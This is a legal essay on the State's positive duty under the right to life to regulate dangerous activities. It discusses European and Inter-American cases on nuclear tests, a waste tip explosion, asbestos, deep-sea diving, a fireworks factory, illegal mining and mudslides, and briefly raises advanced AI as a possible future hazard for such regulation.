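# The right to life and the State's duty to regulate dangerous activities, from industrial hazards to advanced AI

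## The right to life as a duty to protect people

The human right to life forbids a State from killing people arbitrarily and requires it to protect them from other threats to their lives, such as a violent neighbour, a badly run factory or a mudslide. If a government knows that a private industry may kill many people and has the power to regulate it but does not, has the government already violated the right to life, or does it do so only once people have died? Courts have faced this question mostly in cases about industrial and natural hazards. It now also arises for advanced artificial intelligence, which some of the researchers who build it think could cause deaths on a very large scale.

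### Two treaties and the bodies that interpret them

The European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention"), formally the *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), binds the member States of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Article 2 begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." It forbids intentional killing and lists the few purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence, for which force that is "absolutely necessary" may cause a death. Governments may suspend some Convention rights in a war or other public emergency, but not Article 2, except in respect of deaths from lawful acts of war.

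The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) ("the Covenant") is open to States across the world and has been in force since 1976. Article 6 recognises an inherent right to life, forbids arbitrary deprivation of life and, like the Convention, requires the law to protect the right. Under Article 2, each State undertakes "to respect and to ensure" the Covenant's rights. A State respects a right by not interfering with it, but ensuring the right can also require the State to act. Lawyers call a duty to act a positive obligation.

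The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ("the Court") interprets the Convention. Individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations can apply to it if they claim to be victims of a violation and have first tried the remedies available in their own country. Under Article 46 of the Convention, States undertake to abide by the Court's final judgments in cases to which they are parties, and the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives, supervises compliance. A judgment against Türkiye therefore binds only Türkiye, but other governments have good reason to read it because the Court will apply the same principles to them. The *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a digest of case law by the Court's registry that does not bind the judges, states that judgments decide individual cases and also "elucidate, safeguard and develop" the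 Convention's rules.

The UN Human Rights Committee ("the Committee"), rather than a court, supervises the Covenant. Its eighteen members serve in a personal capacity. The Committee gives its "Views" on complaints from individuals, but only against States that have also accepted a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol, as most parties to the Covenant have. How far these Views bind States is disputed. The Committee's *General Comment No. 33 on Obligations of States Parties* (2009) concedes that the Committee's function is not, as such, that of a judicial body, but it describes the Views as an "authoritative determination" and derives from the principle of good faith a duty on States to cooperate. It also acknowledges that some States had rejected Views in whole or in part.

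The Human Rights Committee also publishes general comments, which interpret a Covenant right without reference to a particular complaint. Its *General comment No. 36*, published in 2018, interprets the right to life. Article 40 of the Covenant provides for general comments and allows States to respond with observations, but does not make the comments binding. Kanetake analysed domestic cases from several databases and found that national courts accept the output of UN treaty bodies very selectively and sometimes avoid, discount or contest it. A claimant who relies on a general comment therefore still has to persuade a judge to follow it, whereas a State that loses in Strasbourg has already promised to comply with the judgment.

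### From a ban on killing to a duty to protect

Article 2 plainly covers a State's shooting of a demonstrator, but its demands on a State that has killed nobody are harder to define. For these, the European Court of Human Rights still uses the formula from *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about nuclear weapons tests.

Between 1952 and 1967 the United Kingdom tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific and in Australia, involving more than 20,000 servicemen. L.C.B.'s father, a catering assistant in the Royal Air Force, was present at four explosions at Christmas Island in 1957 and 1958 and took part in the clean-up. Servicemen there had orders to line up in the open, facing away from the blast with their eyes closed and covered. Doctors diagnosed L.C.B. with leukaemia in about 1970, when she was about four, and her hospital records list her father's radiation exposure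 as a possible cause. She had chemotherapy until she was ten, and survived. In December 1992 she learned of a veterans' association report of high cancer rates among the children of Christmas Island veterans, and she lodged her application in April 1993.

The Court had no jurisdiction over her complaint that the authorities had never monitored her father's radiation dose, because she had not raised it at the earlier stage of the proceedings and because the tests took place before January 1966, when the United Kingdom first accepted individual applications. Her remaining complaint under Article 2 was that between 1966 and 1970 the authorities should have warned her parents and monitored her health, so that doctors could have diagnosed the disease sooner.

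On that complaint, the Court held that Article 2 requires a State to refrain from intentional and unlawful killing and also to "take appropriate steps to safeguard the lives of those within its jurisdiction". Nobody had suggested that the United Kingdom intended to kill L.C.B., so the judges asked whether it had done "all that could have been required of it" to prevent an avoidable risk to her life.

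The judges ruled against her unanimously, chiefly because of what officials could have known at the time. Radiation measurements from the island showed no dangerous levels in the areas where ordinary servicemen were stationed, so in the late 1960s the authorities could reasonably have been confident that her father was unharmed. Since there were no individual dose records, the judges also considered the possibility that officials had reason to worry about him. They held that even then, the State would have had to act on its own initiative only if it had appeared likely at that time that his exposure might create a real risk to his daughter's health.

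The scientific evidence did not establish that a father's exposure to radiation could cause leukaemia in his child. A study published in 1990 had found a statistical association between the radiation doses of fathers who worked at the Sellafield nuclear plant in England and leukaemia in their children. Two people who had fallen ill sued the plant's operator. After ninety days of hearings and oral evidence from more than thirty experts, an English judge concluded in 1993 that the evidence tilted "decisively" against them. He gave great weight to studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, which showed no significant increase in leukaemia. The European Court of Human Rights held that it could not fault officials for failing to act in the 1960s on a link that was still unsubstantiated decades later. It added that monitoring might not have made the illness less severe, since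 the medical experts disagreed on this. The court did not decide whether parents should be told of a known danger to their child even if the information would not help.

The State had failed to keep the dose records that might have shown how much radiation the father received. The Court did not count this failure against the State because it lay outside the Court's jurisdiction. Where the Court does have jurisdiction, a government's failure to look for a danger might well matter a great deal, because the test in later judgments covers what the authorities ought to have known as well as what they did know.

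*L.C.B.* concerned a hazard that the State had created. The Court has since extended the same principle to any activity, public or private, that can endanger life. Examples in the Court's guide include hospitals, trains, building sites, a playground, deep-sea diving and the dangerous activities in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a fatal explosion at a rubbish tip.

A claim does not depend on a death either. L.C.B. was alive when she brought hers. According to the guide, the Court has also examined complaints from people whose lives were at risk, even though the risk had not yet materialised, if it was persuaded that the threat was serious. In one such case, the applicants complained that Hungary had excluded them from a witness protection programme. But in *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), the Court held that Article 2 did not apply to former ship repair workers who had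 breathed asbestos, because their present conditions were neither life-threatening nor an inevitable precursor to a rare cancer associated with asbestos. The Committee takes a broader view, that a State may violate Article 6 of the Covenant by its handling of a reasonably foreseeable threat even if nobody dies.

### The framework, operational and procedural duties

The duty to protect life has several parts, and a State can breach one while fulfilling the others. The framework duty requires the State to have laws, regulators and enforcement that deter threats to life. The operational duty requires it to take practical steps against a particular danger when the authorities know or ought to know of a "real and immediate risk" to life. The Court laid down this test in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection. The procedural duty requires the State to investigate deaths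 and hold those responsible to account.

An invented example shows how they differ. A company stores toxic gas at a chemical plant on the edge of a town. Parliament has never required such plants to hold a licence, and no inspector has the power to enter them. In March an engineer writes to the provincial governor that a valve on the main tank is leaking and that a rupture would send gas into the housing estate across the road. The governor's office files the letter without acting on it. In October the tank bursts and forty residents die. Prosecutors open no inquiry, and nobody establishes why the tank failed or who had read the letter.

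The State failed in its framework duty by having no licensing law. That failure began the day the plant opened and does not depend on the engineer's letter, because licensing and inspection are meant to control a dangerous kind of business before anyone reports a fault. The State failed in its operational duty when the governor did not act. From March the authorities knew of the danger that a particular tank posed to a particular row of houses, and they could have ordered a repair, shut the plant or moved the residents. Even if the engineer had never written, a claimant could still argue that officials ought to have discovered the leak. Finally, the State failed in its procedural duty when prosecutors did nothing about the forty deaths.

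Even with a good licensing law, the governor would be at fault for ignoring the letter, and a thorough inquiry in November would not make up for the lack of such a law. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) confirms that failing to investigate can be a separate breach of the Covenant. Under the Comment, the actions of any branch or level of government can make the State responsible, and the executive cannot avoid that responsibility by pointing to another branch, so the government could not excuse itself by blaming parliament or the prosecutors.

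In the example, the framework and operational failures are both complete before October. A resident of the estate might not have been able to bring a case against the government in Strasbourg in April, though, because a claimant must show a personal stake in the violation as well as a gap in the law.

### Why the State answers and not the company

The company in the example may have been grossly negligent, but it has breached neither treaty, because only States owe duties under them. Article 1 of the Convention requires the "High Contracting Parties" to secure the rights in it. Article 34 allows individuals to apply only against one of those parties, so the Court would have to reject an application against the company. The Committee likewise reads the Covenant's obligations as binding States and having no "direct horizontal effect", which means that one private party cannot invoke them as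 such against another in international law.

Under this duty, the State answers for its own failure to protect people from an explosion, not for causing it. Stoyanova (2023), in *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, observes that in most cases of this type the immediate cause of the harm was not an act of the State. The complaint is that the State should still have protected the person, for instance by warning of a hazard or controlling a third party. One practical reason for giving the State this duty is that a resident can sue after an accident, but only public authorities can make a licence compulsory, close a plant or prosecute its directors.

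Under national law, the families could still sue the company for negligence, and its managers might face criminal charges. *General Comment No 24* (2017) of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights notes that some legal systems also give individuals direct recourse against businesses for violations of economic, social and cultural rights. These remedies also bear on the State's own duty, because an unenforced licensing law will deter very little.

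State responsibility for omissions may have no clear limit, because after almost any accident a lawyer can name something the State might have done to prevent it. Stoyanova calls the potential reach of positive obligations boundless and notes the paradox that the more a State does to protect people, the easier it becomes to hold it responsible for not doing enough. She also warns that protection involves coercion and a loss of personal freedom, which a political community may not want to accept. The Court limits the duty case by case, through requirements like those that defeated the claim in L.C.B. It has not adopted a general theory of positive obligations, and in 1988 it expressly declined to develop one.

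A claimant who alleges that a State has violated the right to life by leaving an industry unregulated must therefore show that the activity is dangerous enough to call for regulation and that the State did less about it than could reasonably be expected. The authorities must have known of the danger, or had reason to know of it, with enough certainty to act; under the Covenant, the threat must have been reasonably foreseeable. The claimant must also be personally affected, which is difficult to show when the danger threatens everyone equally. Finally, the State must have owed the duty to the claimant, even if the company operates in one country and the deaths would occur in another.

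## The duty to regulate dangerous activities

The European Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on regulating dangerous activities is *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). A Grand Chamber of seventeen judges, the formation that hears the most important cases, decided whether Türkiye had failed to protect people who died when a rubbish tip in Istanbul exploded. The judges set out what the regulation of a dangerous activity must contain, and the Court has since repeated their account in cases about asbestos and deep-sea diving.

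### The explosion at Ümraniye

From the early 1970s, four districts of Istanbul dumped household waste on a hillside in Ümraniye, under the authority of Istanbul City Council. The nearest built-up area was then about 3.5 kilometres away. People later built houses around the tip without permission, and by 1991 some stood fifty metres from the waste. Maşallah Öneryıldız, who had moved from south-eastern Turkey, built his house there in 1988 and shared it with twelve relatives.

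Rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when it makes up between 5 and 15 per cent of the air. Turkish regulations of 14 March 1991 required drainage systems to draw off the gas and forbade new tips within 1,000 metres of housing. A few weeks later Ümraniye District Council was preparing to sue the city council and the other districts over the tip, and asked a court to appoint experts to inspect it. The experts reported on 7 May 1991 that the site had no fence, no gas collection and no means of preventing a methane explosion. They wrote "May God preserve us" because the houses were so close.

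The four councils that used or ran the tip received the report on 27 May. Three of them asked the court to set the report aside, complaining that the experts had drawn it up without their knowledge, but they never filed their full arguments and the proceedings lapsed. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the authorities to make the tip comply with the regulations, and the city council resisted. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye, Şinasi Öktem, asked a court to close the tip temporarily. The city council opposed him, arguing that it had already invited tenders to redevelop the site and that his own district had done nothing to decontaminate it. Ümraniye then gave notice that it would allow no more dumping from 15 May 1993.

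The methane exploded at about eleven in the morning on 28 April 1993, seventeen days before that date. The waste slid down the hill and buried about ten houses. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of Öneryıldız's close relatives.

Three civil engineering professors appointed by the public prosecutor divided the fault into eighths. They assigned two eighths to the city council, for leaving the tip's technical problems unsolved since 1970 and failing to offer another site, and two eighths to the district council, for attracting illegal housing and leaving no buffer zone. They assigned two eighths to the residents for settling there, one eighth to the Ministry of the Environment for poor monitoring, and one eighth to the government for encouraging illegal settlements through repeated amnesties.

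The prosecutor thought the authorities might be guilty of negligent homicide, which carried four to ten years in prison if more than one person had died. Under Turkish law, however, an administrative council decided whether to prosecute officials. The council sent only two people for trial, Öktem and the mayor of Istanbul, and only for negligence in the performance of their duties. In 1996 a criminal court convicted both and imposed the minimum sentence of three months, which it converted into fines of about 9.70 euros and then suspended. Öneryıldız separately won damages worth about 2,285 euros from the authorities, who never paid.

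### Which activities Article 2 covers

The Turkish government argued that the right to life did not extend to every accident or disaster. If it did, the government said, merely being near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory could give rise to a potential violation. The worry is reasonable, because every industrial country permits activities that will predictably kill some people, and it is not obvious that human rights judges should decide which are acceptable.

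The Court answered that the duty to safeguard life applies to any activity, public or private, that may put people's lives at risk, and especially to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. The government's concerns were relevant only at a later stage of the analysis. The harmfulness of the hazard, the remoteness of the risk, the identity of those who created it and whether they acted deliberately all help to determine whether a State has broken its duty, but they do not rule out the duty from the start.

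A person who lives beside an airport can therefore rely on Article 2 but must still show that the State regulated the airport badly or ignored a danger. How much this protects governments depends on how strictly judges apply those tests.

### What regulation must contain

The framework duty comes first among the State's obligations. For dangerous activities, the Court held in *Öneryıldız* that the rules must suit the special features of the activity and the level of risk to human life, so a general law of negligence may well fall short. It gave the following requirements:

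- The rules must govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity.
- They must compel everyone concerned to take practical measures that protect the people whom the activity might endanger.
- They must give particular weight to the public's right to information.
- They must provide procedures for finding shortcomings in the technical processes and errors by those responsible at different levels.

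The first requirement covers every stage of an activity. Licensing allows an authority to refuse a badly designed plant before anyone is in danger, while supervision is meant to catch risks that grow afterwards, such as the gas that built up at Ümraniye. The last requirement is needed because the rules themselves may be wrong, even when an operator follows all of them. A State needs a way to discover such flaws and to trace mistakes to a ministry or an inspector as well as to the operator.

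The judges took the right to information from earlier cases under Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. One of these, *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), concerned toxic emissions from a fertiliser factory. At Ümraniye the government could not show that it had given residents any information that would have helped them judge the danger. The Court added that a warning alone would not have discharged the State's duty, because the authorities could have made the tip safer.

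The list provides little detail on how strict each rule must be, but it gives claimants specific points to check a statute against. They could check a law on advanced AI in the same way, although the Court wrote the list with physical industries in mind.

### Why Türkiye's rules were not enough

Türkiye had safety regulations for rubbish tips and laws on slum clearance. The judges in *Öneryıldız* therefore asked whether those rules were open to criticism and whether the authorities had complied with them. They began with the experts' report, which they regarded as decisive.

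The government argued that the councils had been in dispute over the report and that it had never counted as evidence in Turkish law. The judges saw the councils' objections as signs of a conflict of powers between authorities, or even as delaying tactics. No court had declared the report invalid, and every official inquiry after the explosion had relied on it. The departments that supervised the tip must also have known about methane, because the regulations dealt with it specifically. They knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living nearby, so they also had an operational duty to act.

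The government also blamed Öneryıldız for breaking the law by building where he did. The Court rejected this argument because the authorities could have demolished his house at any time in the five years before the explosion but had not considered it. They had instead collected council tax from the residents and charged them for public services. The amnesties had made it even harder to know whether the State meant to enforce its planning laws. Unlike the Turkish experts, the Court declined to attribute any negligence to the victims.

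The government's best argument was that it could not have moved thousands of people and a twenty-year-old tip overnight. The judges accepted that they must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on a State, but they thought a much smaller measure, installing a gas-extraction system in time, could have worked. The system would not have taken excessive resources, and Turkish regulations already required one.

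The Court concluded unanimously that Türkiye had violated Article 2. The regulatory framework was defective because the authorities had opened and run a tip that did not meet technical standards. It also lacked a coherent system of supervision to make those responsible protect the public and to make the various authorities cooperate. Several bodies had known of the danger for nearly two years and had spent much of that time in dispute with one another.

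A State can therefore breach the framework duty even when its legislation looks adequate. *Öneryıldız* gives less guidance on a State that has no specific rules at all, because the judges could rely on Türkiye's own standards. The Maltese asbestos case is closer to that situation.

### When officials must face criminal proceedings

A State does not have to prosecute someone after every accidental death. In cases of medical negligence, for example, the Court has accepted that civil or disciplinary proceedings may be enough. It required more in *Öneryıldız*, reasoning that often only public authorities know enough to work out what caused such a disaster. Authorities responsible for a dangerous activity that causes deaths must start an independent and impartial investigation without waiting for a complaint. The investigation must be prompt and capable of establishing what happened, finding weaknesses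 in the regulatory system and identifying the officials involved.

Whether the State must also prosecute depends on how serious the fault was. An error of judgment or carelessness does not require prosecution. But if officials fully realised the likely consequences of a danger, had the power to deal with it and still failed to take the necessary measures, not charging them may violate Article 2, even if the victims can claim compensation. Families have no right to a conviction or a particular sentence, but national courts must not allow life-endangering offences to go unpunished.

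The Turkish investigation met this standard. Police reached the site on the day of the explosion, the Interior Ministry ordered an inquiry the next day, and the official inquiries had identified those responsible by mid-July. The trial fell short because the mayors' offence was neglect of official duties, which was unrelated to endangering life, and the criminal court did not decide whether they bore any responsibility for the deaths. The Strasbourg judges called the fines "derisory" and held, by sixteen votes to one, that Türkiye had also violated the procedural duty.

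Judge Türmen, who dissented on this point, agreed that the State had failed to prevent the deaths. But he objected that his colleagues had approved of the investigation and then condemned a verdict based on its findings. In his view, this turned the Court into a further court of appeal on Turkish criminal law. He also compared the mayors with the gynaecologist in *Calvelli and Ciglio*, an earlier Italian case. The gynaecologist knew that a birth was high-risk, took no precautions and was absent during the delivery, yet the Court did not insist on a criminal penalty.

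Türmen's comparison is a problem for the majority. Officials alone may know the cause of a disaster, which is a good reason to make the State investigate, but investigators had already established the cause by the time of the mayors' trial. The majority then needed a reason for punishment. It relied on deterrence, since an official who risks only a suspended fine has little reason to heed the next warning, but it did not explain why this reasoning should apply to mayors and not to doctors.

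The Court has since limited the State's duty to investigate deaths without a complaint. In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), the family of a man who had died of an asbestos-related cancer complained that Malta had never investigated his death. The Court reasoned that he had been exposed for years and that information about asbestos was publicly available by the time he died, so officials were not the only people who could know the cause. It said his family should at least have lodged a complaint and asked for an investigation. The duty to investigate without a complaint is thus strongest after a sudden event that only officials have the information to explain.

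### What makes an activity dangerous

*Öneryıldız* does not define a dangerous activity, but it gives the operation of waste sites as an example. It refers to European texts, among them the Lugano Convention of 1993 on liability for environmental damage, which classifies operating a permanent waste site as a dangerous activity. Only nine States had signed the Convention, so the Court was using it as evidence of European opinion and not as a treaty that bound Türkiye. The duty to safeguard life under Article 2 covers any activity that may put lives at stake, whether or not it is classified as dangerous. If it is, the list of what regulation must contain and the stricter rules on investigation also apply.

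Asbestos is a useful test of the duty to regulate because it kills slowly and industries worldwide used it for decades as an ordinary material. The applicants in *Brincat* were former workers at Malta Drydocks, a State-owned ship repair yard, and the wife and children of a colleague who had died. To repair machinery, the workers broke open its asbestos casing, which released fibres into the air, and then insulated it again with asbestos from the storeroom. The colleague, Mr Attard, worked there from 1959 to 1974 and died in 2006, at sixty-one, of mesothelioma, a rare cancer associated with asbestos.

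The Court applied the same obligations as in *Öneryıldız* to asbestos exposure in Malta, although the government pointed out that everyone breathes in some asbestos and that exposure does not always lead to disease. It found that Malta knew or ought to have known of the danger from the early 1970s and had done nothing about it until 1987. Malta's 1953 dock safety regulations did not mention asbestos or any other carcinogen. The 1987 general workplace rules covered toxic substances but did not name asbestos, and Malta offered no evidence that anyone had enforced them. Laws with specific protective measures followed in 2003 and 2006, when the workers had left the yard or were about to leave.

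The Court accepted that a State might sometimes fulfil its duty through practical measures even without a suitable law. The only such measure Malta could point to was a supply of apparently disposable masks, which experts in an earlier Maltese case had judged inadequate. The Court found that the same failures violated Article 2 in respect of Attard's death and Article 8 in respect of the surviving workers.

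A government can be in breach even if it has never regulated the hazard, and it cannot defend itself by arguing that its own laws did not treat the activity as dangerous. The Court relied mainly on medical research as evidence of the danger. The result for a claimant can still depend on how ill that person is. Attard and his colleagues had worked in the same yard under the same deficient rules, but only his case came under the right to life.

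Deep-sea diving tests the definition in another way, because the divers worked for private companies and plainly knew that the job was risky. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013) concerned seven men who had dived for the North Sea oil industry during its pioneer era, from 1965 to 1990, and who all received disability pensions. A Norwegian commission of inquiry had found that about three in four pioneer divers had suffered accidents or diving disorders and that one in five had lost consciousness during a dive. The Court did not consider the Norwegian State's involvement in the industry in detail, because the duty applies to both private and public activities.

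Despite these injuries, the Court found no violation of Article 2. It judged the regulators by what they could have known at the time. Norwegian authorities had required authorisation for dives, issued detailed safety rules and worked to improve them. They had also granted many exemptions, because they believed that strict rules with exemptions gave them more control than lenient rules. The divers could sue for damages, and the State had set up a special compensation scheme. An industry may therefore be extremely dangerous, and injure a large share of its workforce, without the State breaching the right to life.

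The remaining failure concerned decompression tables, which tell divers how fast they can safely return to normal pressure after working under pressure. Some companies used rapid tables, which probably contributed to the applicants' decompression sickness. Norway did not have standardised tables until 1990, after which the illness became extremely rare. The Court considered this failure under Article 8 because the complaint concerned long-term damage to health rather than sudden changes of pressure that could kill. Its press release, *Norwegian authorities failed to provide deep sea divers with essential information* (2013), records its finding that Norway should have made sure the divers received the information they needed to assess the risk.

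The companies had a commercial reason to prefer fast decompression tables. A case summary from Asianajajaliitto (2013), the Finnish bar association, notes that earlier action by the authorities might have helped to stop companies sooner from using these tables for profit without regard for divers' safety. Strasbourg Observers (2014), a blog on the Court's case law, concludes more broadly that a State must give people essential information about a health risk even while scientists are uncertain of its precise nature and extent. If so, the duty to inform can arise before a duty to restrict the activity.

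In *Case of the Workers of the Fireworks Factory* (2020), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered whether Brazil was responsible for an explosion at a private fireworks factory. The factory, in Santo Antônio de Jesus in the state of Bahia, blew up on 11 December 1998. Most of the victims were women and children. The Court applies the American Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments do not bind European States.

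According to Teixeira (2020), writing for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the Inter-American Court found that Brazil's government had taken no measures to inspect a fireworks factory in Bahia before it exploded, and ordered the country to overhaul safety policies at such plants. Brazilian law already required the State to inspect this kind of work, as the human rights organisation Justiça Global points out in *Inter-American Court condemns Brazil for deaths at a Fireworks Factory in Bahia* (2020). In its press release, *Brazil Is Held Responsible for 60 Dead and Six Injured Following Explosion* (2020), the court held the State responsible for the deaths of 60 people, the injuries of six survivors and the suffering of 100 relatives. Teixeira and Justiça Global both put the number of dead at 64.

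ESCR-Net's *Empregados da Fábrica de Fogos de Santo Antônio de Jesus*, a case summary by a network of human rights groups, lists violations of other rights besides the right to life, including children's rights and the rights to safe working conditions and equality. As in *Öneryıldız*, the government had recognised a hazard in law but failed to control it in practice. The fact that the factory was privately run made no difference to the outcome.

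All four activities can kill people in the course of normal work through a known hazard: methane from waste, fibres from insulation, pressure at depth or explosives in a workshop. In each case, a scientist or an engineer could have explained to the judges how the victims came to harm. The activity need not be unusual or belong to the State, and the deaths need not be sudden. The cases leave more doubt about an activity when experts dispute whether and how its ordinary operation could lead to mass death.

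### Harm by people acting outside the law

Licensing and inspection depend on the regulator being able to find operators, so they do little about people who never apply for a licence. The Court addressed that problem on 3 March 2026 in *Case of Tishkina v. Bulgaria* (2026). The judgment rests on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention, which protects property, not on the right to life in Article 2.

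In the Bulgarian city of Pernik, unlicensed miners dug for shallow coal beneath people's homes and sold it on the black market. According to media reports, about 400 people were digging out 60 to 70 tonnes a day in 2014. Some of their tunnels ran under the house of Elka Atanasova, formerly Tishkina. From 2011 her mother complained repeatedly to the municipality, and she also wrote to the police, the national ombudsman and parliament, while cracks spread across the walls. Atanasova moved out in 2013, and a landslide in July 2015 damaged the house beyond repair.

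Before the landslide, the only tangible efforts to stop the digging near the house came from a private mining company that owned the adjoining land. It repeatedly filled in the tunnel entrances, but the miners reopened them. The mayor fined some miners about 25 to 36 euros, and prosecutors dropped theft cases because the coal was worth too little. Bulgaria made illegal mining a crime only in 2017.

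The Court took into account that the damage came from people working entirely outside the law, possibly in criminal groups, rather than from a hazardous business within an established legal framework. It asked whether the authorities had assessed the extent of the problem, taken meaningful steps to reduce the risks and acted effectively against the miners' conduct, and found that Bulgaria had fallen short on all three. The municipality, the police and the Ministry of Economics had written to one another urging action, but before 2015 none had considered itself competent to act. The authorities at Ümraniye had behaved in much the same way. The Court awarded Atanasova 25,112 euros.

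Three of the seven judges would have declared the case inadmissible because they thought Atanasova should first have sued the State as well as the municipality in the Bulgarian courts. In July 2026 a request to refer the case to the Grand Chamber was still pending, so the judgment was not yet final.

The environmental law organisation ClientEarth, in *European court rules that states have to protect people from illegal activities* (2026), announced that the ruling had consequences beyond Bulgaria. Its headline is broader than the decision, which concerned reasonable measures to protect a house. Still, the decision could arguably be extended to threats to life. The judges took their three questions from *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), an Article 2 case, and repeated that a State's duty to protect property is weaker than its duty to protect life. If Bulgaria had to do more about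 criminals undermining a building, a State should have to do at least as much about criminals who endanger the people inside. However, a claimant relying on Article 2 would have to prove a serious threat to life, which Atanasova did not need to do.

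## How much a State must do

No State can remove every danger to life, and the money it spends on one safety measure could have protected someone else. The leading judgment on how much a State must do about natural hazards is the European Court of Human Rights' *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), which concerned mudslides in the Caucasus. The Court ruled against Russia, even though it accepted that governments need considerable freedom in dealing with such hazards.

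### The mudslides at Tyrnauz

Tyrnauz is a town of about 25,000 people in the Russian republic of Kabardino-Balkariya. Mudslides had come down the Gerhozhansu river almost every year since 1937. A mud collector finished in 1965 protected the town for 35 years, and in early 1999 the authorities added a 38-metre-high dam upstream. On 20 August a mudslide broke the dam and left debris in the channel below.

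Over the next year, officials in the republic received four warnings:

- On 30 August 1999 the Mountain Institute, a state agency that monitored weather hazards at high altitude, called for repairs and an early warning system.
- On 17 January 2000 the institute told the republic's prime minister that rebuilding the dam seemed unfeasible and that observation posts in the mountains were needed to avoid casualties. It offered to provide staff and equipment, and asked for 100,000 roubles (about 4,000 euros) for supplies and transport.
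- On 7 March 2000 the head of the district administration asked the prime minister for money for emergency work, warning of record losses and probable casualties.
- On 7 July 2000 the institute again asked the disaster relief ministry for observation posts.

The authorities apparently did none of this. At about 11 p.m. on 18 July, mud and debris flooded part of the town. By morning the level had dropped, the electricity, gas and water were back on, and residents went home. The government later said an evacuation order was still in force, but witnesses had seen no barriers or warnings. At 1 p.m. a stronger mudslide destroyed the dam, swept its wreckage into the town and brought down part of a nine-storey block of flats. Vladimir Budayev, 47, who had stayed behind to help his wife's parents escape, died in the collapse. The mudslides continued until 25 July. The official death toll was eight,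 although the applicants alleged that another nineteen were missing.

Prosecutors decided on 3 August not to open a criminal investigation. Budayev's widow, Khalimat Budayeva, and other residents sued for damages and lost. The Russian courts found that the mud had flowed at four times the rate the dam could withstand, and concluded that nobody could have predicted or stopped the flow.

### The limits on the duty

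Russia made much the same argument in Strasbourg, where it called the disaster an act of God. Before answering it, the judges set out several principles that favour governments.

States can choose how to protect life, a freedom the Court calls the margin of appreciation. A government that fails to take one measure required by its own law may still fulfil its duty in another way. It might protect a town from mudslides with a dam, with lookouts and sirens, or by moving people out of the way.

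How much the State must do depends on where the threat comes from and how far it can be reduced. The rule in *Öneryıldız* against impossible or disproportionate burdens also applies, since authorities have to set priorities and work with limited resources. That rule carries even more weight in a weather emergency than in the regulation of dangerous activities, because nobody controls the weather. The duty applies to natural hazards to the extent that the danger was imminent and clearly identifiable, and especially where it keeps recurring in an inhabited area.

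According to Stoyanova, the Court distinguishes natural from man-made hazards because it assumes that human activities pose more predictable risks, and so it demands more of States in regulating them. She notes that the Court has not yet explained how imminent or identifiable a natural hazard must be.

However, a natural hazard, such as a river that floods a town every summer, may be easier to predict than an accident in a new kind of factory. Verfassungsblog's *A Cyclical, Foreseeable, Worsening Threat* (2026) argues that heatwaves are now so foreseeable that States must take all reasonable measures against them.

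How much a State must do depends on its control over the danger as well as on how predictable the harm is. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), police could have taken away a student's licensed gun shortly before he used it in a school shooting. The Court accepted that they could not have known of his plan, but still found Finland responsible. Stoyanova concludes that the only apparent basis was the high risk inherent in the misuse of firearms. A State may therefore have to take an easy precaution against a very dangerous object even when it has no reason to expect a particular attack.

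### Why Russia still lost

The European Court of Human Rights found that the exceptional force of the mudslide did not excuse Russia. It reasoned that after Tyrnauz's defences were damaged in 1999, a mudslide of any size could have devastated the town. Officials knew what work the defences needed and when, but Russia gave no reason for not doing it. The only repair money Russia could point to came in 2001, after the disaster.

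Russia did not explain the missing observation posts either. Without them, the authorities could not tell when a mudslide would arrive or how long it would last, so they could not warn residents in advance or evacuate them effectively.

Because States may choose their own methods, the judges also looked for measures that the applicants had not mentioned. They asked Russia what laws, planning policies and safety measures had protected the town at the time. Russia mentioned only the dam and the collector, which it had failed to maintain. The judges concluded that the authorities, though free to choose their methods, had ended up "taking no measures at all" before the disaster.

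That finding may be slightly too strong. A district official had told a local newspaper that the district spent 1.2 million roubles clearing the mud channel, although its finance department later reported that the budget had contained no money for restoration work. Russia did not rely on this spending in its defence, and the Court did not discuss it. The Court would have found it harder to condemn a government that had documented its efforts and explained its choices.

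The judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Article 2 by failing to protect residents and by failing to investigate. Prosecutors had established only that Budayev died when the building collapsed, and no authority had examined whether officials were to blame. Residents who sued had to prove how much of the damage was due to official negligence rather than the mudslide. But only the authorities had the necessary information, and the Russian courts refused to call witnesses or obtain an expert opinion.

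The Court rejected the claim that Russia had also violated the residents' property rights. It was unclear how much damage a repaired dam would have prevented, and a warning could have saved people but not their flats. The Court added that States have more latitude in protecting property from the weather than in protecting lives, for which they must do everything within their power. That phrase makes more sense as requiring everything the authorities could reasonably have been expected to do, because a literal reading would contradict the rule against disproportionate burdens.

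### A flood from a managed reservoir

In *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered a hazard that was partly natural and partly under human control. The Pionerskoye reservoir supplied drinking water to Vladivostok. After heavy rain, its operators sometimes had to release water into the river below to protect the dam.

In June 1999 the head of the state-owned water company warned the city that rubbish and trees were blocking the river channel and that a release of water could flood an area where more than 5,000 people lived. In September the city's emergency commission ordered local authorities to clear and deepen the channel, warn residents and restore the alarm system. Workers removed thirty old car bodies that autumn. In July 2001 city officials inspected the river and found more car bodies, rubbish and trees.

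On 7 August 2001 a month's rain fell in a day. The company increased its release of water from 12 to 167 cubic metres per second, and the water quickly flooded nearby homes. One applicant waded to safety through breast-deep water with her 21-month-old son. None of the applicants was injured, but the Court held that Article 2 protected the three who had been at home, because their lives had been in danger.

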